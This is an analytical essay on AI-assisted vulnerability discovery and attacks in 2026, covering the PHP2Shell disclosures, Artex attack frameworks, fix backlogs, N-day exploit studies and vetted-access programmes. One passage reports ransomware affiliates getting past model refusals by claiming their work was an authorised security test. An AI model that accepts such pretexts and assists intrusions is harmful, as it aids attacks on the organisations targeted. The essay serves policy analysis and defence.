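When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it warned that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Two days later Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, said that attackers who obtained the model would have zero-day exploits for nearly all the world's software, causing chaos. On 10 April Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model.

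Anthropic, Wiblin and Mowshowitz did not say how much damage they expected or how soon. Anthropic's warning is the hardest to test, because the company said only that severe harm was possible. Wiblin and Mowshowitz were more definite, but both described what would happen if attackers had Mythos itself.

In a reply that *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) dates to 6 October, Lambert treated the warnings as a falsifiable prediction that open-weight models would cripple computer infrastructure on an unprecedented scale. The GLM-5.3 model had by then been available for more than a month with little visible effect, so Lambert thought those who made the prediction were "set up to be wrong".

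About two weeks later, a series of serious vulnerabilities emerged that some people called "Black October". News coverage often did not distinguish between the flaws researchers disclosed, the attacks criminals attempted and the damage victims suffered. They need to be considered separately because a flaw may do no harm if the software's maker fixes it in time.

### Flaws disclosed in October

The most alarming disclosure was of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites and web servers, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). Researchers named the flaws PHP2Shell. Under some conditions, either flaw let an outsider run code on the server without a password.

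An audit had found one of the two flaws in 2024. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, explains that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, didn't repair it because the foundation had bigger concerns and nobody could work out how to exploit the flaw. In 2026 two security companies, Calif and Wiz, used leading AI models to find both flaws and build working exploits. AI's role in this case is well established and was defensive. The case shows how AI changes the second step of the chain, since a weakness that experts had set aside as theoretical became an emergency two years later.

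The companies reported the flaws privately, but the secret got out. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that on 20 October a forum user revealed that two severe PHP flaws existed, without explaining how they worked. The PHP developers brought the fix forward to the next day, and many operators shut down their servers while they waited for it. This was sensible, but it means a flaw can be expensive even if nobody exploits it.

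InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the fix. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) adds that several security companies saw attempts before the release. It is unclear whether these attackers used AI. On 30 October, Whittaker judged that a wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted".

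This may be partly because operators reacted quickly and the flaws could be exploited only under certain conditions. Silcock mentions critics who thought the danger was exaggerated because AI-written exploits often rely on unrealistic assumptions about the target. But the danger has not passed. The security company Mallory counted about 884,000 internet-facing machines that reported a PHP version too old to receive a fix, though it did not check how many were vulnerable.

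GitLab, whose software companies use to store and manage their source code, announced another flaw on the same day as the PHP fix, and it received the maximum severity score. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) explains that the flaw affected every version since 2014 and could let an outsider run code on servers that customers managed themselves. The researcher who reported it had also reported three other serious flaws in the same component within a month. GitLab fixed the flaw and saw no sign that anyone had used it in an attack. The Hacker News does not credit AI with the discovery, although people often mention the flaw as an example of AI-driven danger.

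The wider increase in disclosures is clearer. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in a speech on 3 November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates and that Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand in a month. He credited AI with speeding up discovery and repair. But experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

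### Attacks with AI tools

Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. This statement is compatible with the earlier one because the attackers were mostly not using the newly discovered flaws. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency found that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the AI agents relied on tools a typical attacker would already have. Within minutes, the agents found forgotten access keys and badly protected services that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

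The attackers ran what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, harnesses that security testers had built to break into systems with permission. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The frameworks worked fast, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. They also generated a lot of network activity, which made them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future ones might be stealthier. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

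The framework that attracted the most attention was Artex, a free program released in July. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people were misusing it within weeks. After 8 October, Artex was no longer available on GitHub, the site where developers share code. By late November, 8,427 Artex control pages had been counted exposed on the internet, and 7,596 of them had first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, but the removal did not stop Artex from spreading. One would expect the same if a hosting site deleted an open-weight model.

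On 5 December the FBI issued its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's preferred term for AI.) The warning describes campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. The attackers used Artex and similar frameworks for most stages of an intrusion, from looking for targets' weak points to stealing data. They often combined several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control, and did this much faster than people could. The FBI therefore advises organisations to have their systems cut off stolen passwords and infected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards.

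It is well established that AI played a role in these campaigns, but not what the campaigns achieved. ThreatRoundup notes that the FBI named no victims, gave no number of incidents and said people were still choosing the targets. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US government's civilian cyber-defence body, had responded to "numerous" attacks on federal, state and local bodies in which the attackers used automated AI tools.

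Researchers at the security company SOCRadar found an exposed server belonging to affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen. Affiliates are criminals who carry out attacks using a ransomware group's tools and brand, usually for a share of the ransom. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that the server held 8,257 messages from 133 sessions with AI models and that the operation had targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

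Human operators wrote instructions for each victim and approved every step that the models carried out. They used commercial models through an online service. If a model refused, they described the work as an authorised security test rather than switching to another model. The safeguards inconvenienced these attackers, but they could often get past them this way.

The affiliates broke in through known flaws in remote-access and administration products. After that, reused passwords helped them most. In one case, a single password gave them access to the victim's servers, backups and security controls. Their logs show mixed results against the better monitoring software that large companies use. The operation fits the chain closely, because AI helped the affiliates attack more organisations at once but did not reliably get them past internal defences.

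### Damage

Companies in Japan must report breaches of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission, whose *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) counts the reports that involve unauthorised access.

| Month in 2026 | Breach reports | Reports affecting more than a million people |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 5 |
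| September | 303 | 5 |
| October (to the 16th) | 830 | 22 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports that companies had disclosed only 1,256 such incidents in the entire previous fiscal year. The total number of people affected by leaks since April is about 260 million, roughly twice Japan's population, because many people are counted more than once.

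The 830 reports may reflect a much smaller number of separate attacks, though. If a company pays a contractor to handle its customers' data and someone breaks into the contractor, both may report the same breach. If the contractor has many clients, each of them may report it too. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes one attack on 13 November, against the company Plaid, that affected about 2,200 other companies. If each had filed a report, this attack alone would have produced more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October. The increase still appears real, because the article also cites a private survey that found 52 breaches at such service providers in November, compared with fewer than ten a month until the summer.

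AI's role in most of the Japanese breaches is an inference, as the commission's figures do not show whether attackers used it. *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools", while News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* says more cautiously that attackers may have used Chinese-developed AI. The timing does fit the British and American warnings, and an AI agent that attacks one company after another would produce this kind of surge.

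In the same month, a ransomware group called n0n listed more than 40 port authorities and shipping companies in 18 countries as its victims. *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (Cimpanu, 2026) traces the break-ins to their shared IT provider, probably CyberLogitec in South Korea. The group demanded $1.2 billion in total. Most victims refused to pay, and n0n published their data.

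Cimpanu calls this one of the largest cyberattacks on the maritime industry since NotPetya, and each attack reached many companies through a single supplier. But NotPetya stopped Maersk from working, while n0n mainly threatened to publish its victims' data. The $1.2 billion is the amount n0n demanded, so it is a poor guide to the victims' losses. Cimpanu does not report that n0n used AI.

A bigger loss may have occurred at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, which suspended withdrawals at the end of October amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions of dollars. If those suspicions are right, the theft alone could exceed the $1 billion threshold in California's definition. Lambert warns against treating the case as a sign of new harm from AI, because cryptocurrency companies have long suffered large thefts.

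The clearest link between AI and a named victim is an October incident at the European Commission, in which Martin writes that attackers reportedly used Artex. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some of the attacks in the NCSC's cases caused downtime and others gave the intruders a foothold in a network from which to continue.

People can also blame AI or hackers for ordinary breakdowns. In November, widespread outages in the US affected Microsoft's services and several federal agencies. Skinner notes that officials attributed most of the outages to technical problems, though the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident.

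### How the predictions have held up

Anthropic was right that the capability would spread quickly. Less than six months later, Fasano and colleagues announced that comparable models had arrived. Wiblin's "actual disaster" and Mowshowitz's "chaos" have so far been too strong. By early December attackers had a downloadable model close to Mythos Preview and were using AI more often, but nobody had shown that AI caused losses on the scale of NotPetya. Mowshowitz was more accurate about the flaws themselves, which researchers were finding in large numbers. Lambert finds that warning more reasonable than the other two and thinks the chaos has so far been confined to people who run large digital products.

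About two weeks after claiming that little had changed, Lambert revised that view. In the reply of 30 October, Lambert accepted that the first post should have defined a "fine" outcome and given more credit to people who had calmly predicted a period of instability. Lambert now expects the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works, and argues that this counts as "fine" only for someone who already expected trouble. The two sides are now closer than their original language suggested, because a year of costly break-ins without a collapse would fit both Anthropic's warning and Lambert's revised view.

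The record is also short. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for little more than three months when the FBI issued its warning, and break-ins can take weeks to be discovered. According to Cimpanu, intruders had access to the systems of the database company PingCAP from 9 September to 7 October. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) reports that Horne expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, so the absence of one in the first autumn is weak evidence against his forecast.

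The events of the autumn also don't show whether Lambert is right that the world could have coped with an open-weight Mythos in April, because defenders had been working with Mythos Preview for more than four months when GLM-5.3 became available. Fasano and colleagues say that the companies with early access had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If those companies repaired enough of them, restricting access helped limit the damage in the autumn, and an April release would have gone worse than Lambert supposes. If most remained unrepaired, restricting access achieved little, and the limited damage so far must have other causes, such as the difficulty of the later steps.

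## From finding flaws to fixing them

By early November, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The case for wide access depends on a better result, because it assumes that attackers can no longer use a flaw once defenders find it. That is true only if someone writes each fix and the people who run the software install it, and the repairs make a difference only if programs contain few enough flaws.

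### Could defenders run out of flaws to fix?

Researchers look for flaws on the theory that every repair leaves fewer for criminals to find. In the early 2000s the security engineer Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, checked this theory against data on published flaws and found no good evidence that software was improving. The rate at which people found flaws in each program may have stayed the same for years, as it would if the supply were practically endless. In that case, a researcher who publishes a flaw hardly reduces the supply, and may tell criminals about a weakness they would never have found.

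In 2014 Schneier asked whether flaws are sparse or dense, and the security specialist Dan Geer took up the question in a speech. Fixing one flaw is a real improvement if a program has six, but changes almost nothing if it has six thousand. Geer proposed that the US government buy every flaw on the market and publish it, which makes sense only if flaws are sparse.

How much defenders gain by fixing a given number of flaws depends on how many the program contains. Suppose attackers know 20 flaws in a program, and defenders find and fix 100 at random. If the program contains 200 flaws, the defenders fix half of them, and on average 10 of the attackers' 20 remain unfixed. If it contains 10,000, the defenders fix only 1%, and on average 19.8 remain unfixed. For a total of N flaws, the expected number left is 20 × (1 − 100/N).

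Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, but researchers can measure how often two people find the same one, which should happen more often when there are fewer to find. The research organisation RAND studied about 200 zero-days and found that an average of 6.9 years passed between private discovery and public disclosure, and that the chance of someone else finding a given one was about 5.7% a year (*Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities*, 2017). *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that 12.7% of flaws were rediscovered overall, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. In those two products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. The two studies' rates are not directly comparable, because RAND's is yearly and the other is a share of all the flaws studied.

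These rates do not show whether flaws are sparse. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ablon, Herr and colleagues, 2017) explains that people may rarely find the same flaw because there are so many, or because each one is hard to find. An AI tool that makes flaws easy to find could let defenders remove most of them if they are few but well hidden, but it would give both attackers and defenders more than they can use if flaws are dense.

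Some evidence suggests that a single program can run low on flaws. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found signs of this in OpenBSD, although a later analysis with more data found that the decline started later and was slower. Mythos Preview has since found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, so the supply had not run out. Curl may be closer to running out, since the same model found only one minor flaw there. Whether defenders can find all the flaws therefore probably depends on the program and on how thoroughly people have already searched it.

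### When both sides use the same tools

Rescorla's argument relied on rediscovery being rare, which other engineers immediately challenged. Cramer (2004), in *Re*, objected that Rescorla had inferred a low chance of rediscovery from the large number of bugs in software. On a mailing list that June, Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that in his experience people tended to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that nobody had studied the question enough.

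If Simon was right, the total number of flaws is less important than the number that both sides can find. Suppose that both sides' tools can detect only the same 150 of the 10,000 flaws in the earlier example. Defenders who fix 100 of those will leave attackers with about 7 of their 20, instead of 19.8. The other 9,850 flaws are still there, but nobody can find them for now.

AI probably increases this overlap, because many people now search with the same few models. In November Anthropic lowered some of its published totals after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its own other findings (*About this dashboard*, 2026). People outside the company also find the same flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 that had already been fixed when Anthropic reported them. But the overlap is far from complete. GPT-6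 Cyber found another 81 serious flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had searched the browser with Mythos Preview.

This strengthens the case for giving defenders good models early, since defenders can then remove flaws before attackers' models find them. It also weakens Rescorla's case for leaving flaws alone. VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, warned in June that attackers might find and use some of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog before Anthropic reported them.

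New code adds flaws, which can offset some or all of the repairs. Suppose a program starts with 200 flaws and defenders fix 100 a year. If its developers add 40 a year, 140 remain after one year and 80 after two. If they add 100, the total stays at 200. Even then the repairs help, because each year they remove about half of the flaws that attackers already know. Attackers have to keep searching for others, although AI makes that search easier too.

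Developers can reduce the supply of new flaws by checking code with AI before they release it. Anthropic also recommends rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors, and adding protections that block whole classes of exploit. If the office program were written in such a language and still lacked its length check, an overlong name would cause an error instead of overwriting neighbouring memory. These changes take years, and they do little to prevent flaws such as the hospital website showing one patient's record to another.

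### From a possible flaw to a fix

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its search of open-source software, so readers can see where findings get stuck. Its models first produce a candidate, meaning a crash or a suspected flaw. One of six outside security firms then reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainer. The maintainer has to understand the report, write a fix or check a proposed one, make sure it breaks nothing else and release it. Users then have to install the new version.

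By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. That percentage is slightly high because it includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that a maintainer was unlikely to fix, for instance because the faulty code cannot normally be reached. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, including 3,225 sent without outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed reports. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports and fixed 629 flaws.

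Reports have been arriving faster than fixes, as shown by comparing these totals with the 22 May totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026).

| Anthropic's open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
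| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about 3 a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic sent no more. This estimate is rough because some of the unchecked reports will be false alarms that need no fix, maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and they had had the most recent reports for only a few days.

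There are other reasons to treat the totals with caution. When Garrity compared Anthropic's published records around the end of August, the dashboard showed 421 fixes but the detailed ledger listed only 202. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The gap was much larger than in the sample of 198 reports that Anthropic had professionals review in April. Maintainers may rate a flaw lower because they know, for example, that nobody outside a company can reach the faulty component. If they are right, the backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests, but they still have to read the reports to find out.

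Maintainers were already struggling in May. Other people had been sending them large numbers of poor AI-generated reports, and several maintainers told Anthropic that they had very little capacity left. Some asked the company to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to write fixes. Anthropic said that a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only patched flaws, so the typical wait must be longer.

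Companies that search their own code get much better results. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that finds flaws and proposes fixes, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic says this is because the companies were repairing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Wide access to AI does lead to repairs, at least for such companies, but much open-source software lacks a person with the time and authority to accept a fix.

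### What attackers learn from a fix

Releasing a fix protects the people who install it but endangers those who don't, because attackers can locate the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. This comparison used to take experts days or weeks, especially for commercial programs whose makers do not publish their source code. The WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited. A 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 publicly known flaws.

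In its June 2026 N-day study, Anthropic measured how much AI shortens this work. The researchers gave each model the changed source code from 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, along with working copies of the engine from before and after each fix. They withheld the original bug reports and the tests that Mozilla's developers had written for the fixes, since the tests might have shown how to trigger the flaws. The models had no internet access. To succeed, a model had to write an exploit that read a secret from a file that code in a web page cannot normally reach, and that failed against the repaired version.

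Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes. It then built working exploits for 8, the first in just under an hour and all of them in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two exploits. The flaw behind the first exploit became visible in Mozilla's public source code 18 days before users received the repaired browser. As in Anthropic's earlier Firefox tests, these exploits were not complete attacks on the browser.

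The researchers then tested the models on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. The models had no source code, so they worked from the compiled program, Microsoft's short public notices and a rough machine-made reconstruction of the code. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. The first crash took 31 minutes, which Axios reported as the time needed to write an exploit. Mythos Preview was also the only model to produce complete attacks, using 8 of the flaws to take an ordinary user to full control of the machine. These attacks cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

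An attacker would need some access to a Windows machine before using any of the eight attacks, and the tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models. But the study shows how little time administrators now have to install updates. Microsoft's automatic service for business computers, which is fairly quick by industry standards, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of machines and forces a restart on day 11. Anthropic calculates that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight attacks before any of those machines received the update. Microsoft had also rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview used 13 of them to crash the system. Administrators may therefore be making a mistake if they delay updates for flaws with those ratings.

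The usual disclosure rules protect users less than they used to. Researchers often wait about 45 days after a fix comes out before publishing details of the flaw, so that users have time to install the fix. If a model can work out those details from the fix in an afternoon, the wait mainly withholds them from people without such a model. A maintainer could hide a security fix among ordinary changes, but a model can read all of the changes, and users would no longer know that the update was urgent.

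Installing fixes quickly cannot solve the whole problem either. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Mandiant said in March that fixes arrived an average of seven days after exploits. When the exploit comes first, attackers already know the flaw, so releasing a fix can only help.

### Help for maintainers

Models that find flaws can also write fixes, as OpenAI's did in its search of the Linux kernel. But a maintainer still has to check that a patch removes the cause of the problem. A careless patch for the office program might reject the 500-character name in the report but accept a 499-character name that causes the same problem. A stricter patch might reject real customers' names. Checking a patch takes less time than writing one from scratch, but the maintainer will be responsible for the code for years and may be reluctant to accept it without fully understanding it.

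AI companies have offered maintainers money, tools and free use of their models. Anthropic formed a partnership with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort and process bug reports. Its Claude for Open Source programme supports maintainers and contributors, and the company has promised to scan any open-source package that it starts using. This kind of help is most useful when it pays for someone's time, because free use of a model that finds more flaws could easily leave a volunteer with a longer list and no more time to work through it.

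A few organisations are trying to share the work instead. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell, the Linux Foundation created Akrites, and the software security company Chainguard created Athena, all to coordinate the handling of vulnerabilities. If ten researchers find the same flaw with the same model, a shared service can check the finding and send the maintainer a single report.

### Gold Eagle

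The US government launched its own service of this kind, Gold Eagle, in July 2026. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) traces it to Executive Order 14409. The Treasury houses it, and The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* lists the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as supporters. Participation is voluntary. Researchers submit flaws through VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's existing reporting system. Software analyses the reports and ranks them by urgency, and human analysts decide which ones to raise with the software's makers.

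A month after Gold Eagle's launch, Cybersecurity Dive reported that experts doubted it would achieve much. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said that Carnegie Mellon's team did not have the money for enough analysts, so reports might wait weeks or months. That would add another queue before reports reached the maintainers. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, expected most people to keep reporting flaws directly to the software's makers and to use Gold Eagle only when a problem needed national coordination.

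Moussouris also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be "a juicy target for adversaries". This objection is serious because a spy who broke into VINCE could obtain flaws in hundreds of programs without finding them himself, and use them until the makers released fixes. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reported that the service's success would depend on whether companies trusted it enough to share what they found.

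Supporters see more value in the later steps. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it could tell a software maker which of fifty flaws to fix first and tell a water utility what to do until the fix arrives. Even Lorenc, whose company runs a competing service, called this "a really important role for the government". But in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Muncaster (2026) reports a critic's objection that coordination does not provide the engineers or scheduled downtime needed to install fixes, and that federal agencies already miss their deadlines.

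It is hard to tell who was right. Moussouris urged the government to measure the situation at the start so that people could later judge whether Gold Eagle had helped. The government does not appear to have published how many flaws makers fixed sooner because of it, or how many machines received fixes faster.

### Devices that never get an update

Some machines cannot install a fix when it comes out. A factory may stop its control system for maintenance only once or twice a year. A hospital scanner may run software that only the manufacturer is allowed to change. The maker of a cheap internet-connected camera may have gone out of business. PHP2Shell exposed a similar problem on ordinary servers, where hundreds of thousands ran software versions too old to receive a fix.

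A published fix can make things worse for the owners of these machines. Their machines still have the flaw, and attackers now have a guide to it and an easy way to turn it into an exploit. If a new laptop and an old scanner run the same software, the fix protects the laptop but puts the scanner at greater risk. How much greater depends on what attackers could already do. A camera that has gone ten years without an update probably has several well-known flaws, so another gives attackers little. But a control system that has missed only its latest update may have had no flaws that attackers knew about until the fix was published.

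Owners can still make a flaw harder to reach. A hospital can put the scanner on a separate network that accepts connections only from the computers that need it. If the office program were too old to repair, a filter in front of the server could discard any name longer than 64 characters. Anthropic recommends stronger default settings, logins that require more than a password and thorough records of network activity, partly because none of these depends on a particular fix arriving in time. Users sometimes write their own fixes for open-source programs that nobody supports any more, and Cybersecurity Dive suggests that Gold Eagle could tell other users about those fixes. But all of these measures require somebody who knows that the machine exists, what software it runs and what would break if it lost its connection.

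## What happened when access was limited to vetted defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave their strongest models to approved defenders in 2026. Anthropic began by picking about 50 organisations itself, while OpenAI set up checks that it hoped thousands of people would pass. In November Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, published a study of what happened at the best-known organisations Anthropic picked.

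### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, together with Mythos Preview. The twelve launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model, but Anthropic did not name them. Members could use it to search their own programs and open-source software for flaws, and to practise breaking into their own systems. Once Anthropic's free credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

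In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

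This method favours organisations that make software over those that only use it. A company whose program runs in 5,000 hospitals is a good candidate and a single hospital is not, because all 5,000 can install the company's fix for a flaw. That makes sense for flaws in code, but the method does less about forgotten access keys and badly protected services, which each hospital has to find on its own network. AI-assisted attackers exploited both kinds of weakness in the autumn. Anthropic itself wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

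### Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, two months before Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes checks on the user as well as the request, because defenders and attackers could both ask a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". Approved users still may not steal data, create malicious software or test a system without permission.

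On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI prefers to set objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and to automate the checks over time. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer requests and to analyse programs without their source code.

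In June OpenAI made the scheme part of a larger project called Daybreak, and in August it added two tiers. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, offers general models with safeguards adjusted for security work. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically to find flaws and write exploits.

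In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced security requests without Blue access and 2.0% with it, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red-tier model, completed 95%. Blue may help much more with everyday tasks, but the number of people who have passed an identity check is a poor measure of how many can get help with an exploit. To reach small organisations, OpenAI also lets approved security companies build its models into products and services for their clients, who don't have to apply.

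### What applicants have to prove

In October Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach when its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access to Mythos and other models. Anthropic placed existing Glasswing members in the highest tier. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
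|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

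Anthropic says its ordinary models "block most cyber work". In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), van de Meer, who writes a German technology blog, describes how Claude Opus 5.5 broke off an answer mid-session and a weaker model took over. Anthropic's monitors examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a suspicious file can trigger a block even if the request is harmless. Van de Meer went through verification the same day.

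An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls its employees' devices, and provide evidence of its skill. A small testing firm can qualify if it has been in business for a year, employs two certified testers and can show a recent, redacted client report. The US government helps Anthropic review applications for Specialized Access.

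Approved users may work on their own organisation's systems, or look for flaws in other companies' software under the rules of bug bounties and coordinated disclosure. A firm that tests its clients' systems needs separate approval, and may show them only finished results that its own staff have reviewed. No tier permits extortion, physical damage or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally keeps records of approved users' sessions so that people can review any that its monitors flag. These records may describe unfixed flaws, so Anthropic has to protect them almost as carefully as the model.

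These checks can show who an applicant is and what work they have done, but not what they will do later. An approved tester could still sell an exploit, although the monitoring makes this riskier. The identity checks also do not stop someone who steals an approved account, so many of Anthropic's conditions concern logins, access keys and devices. Vetting will keep out most opportunistic criminals, but an intelligence service has the time and money to plant an employee at an approved firm or break into one.

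### Mosk's comparison

To measure the effect of access, Mosk needed similar companies that could not get Mythos. The study compares 13 organisations that had access (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese companies. Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025. It also bars Russian companies, but few of them publish their flaws in the international catalogue that Mosk used. The nine in the study disclosed only ten flaws in the period, so adding them made almost no difference.

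The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares rates of growth. Suppose that companies with access go from 30 disclosed flaws a month to 90, while companies without it go from 10 to 15. Disclosures tripled with access and grew by half without it, so the effect of access is a doubling (3 ÷ 1.5). This assumes that all the companies would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Mosk's equation is

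log(1 + N) = α + δ + β × access

where N is the number of flaws a company disclosed in a month, α accounts for the company's usual level, δ accounts for anything that affected every company that month, and "access" is 1 for a company that has Mythos and 0 for one that does not. The effect of access is β.

Over the six months before and the six months after the launch, β was 0.784, which means access multiplied disclosures by about 2.2 (e^0.784), an increase of about 120%. Members had averaged 29 flaws a month each, so this is about 36 more. The estimate is uncertain because there were only 13 members, and the plausible range is roughly 40% to 240%.

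The additional flaws included serious ones and ones that are hard to find. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which Mosk defines as those with an above-median score for potential damage, rose about two and a half times. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may see a record, rose about as much as those of flaws that cause a crash. The median time between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the members weren't just publishing old reports. Flaws credited to the members' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per member to 32, which is the clearest sign that the model itself was finding them.

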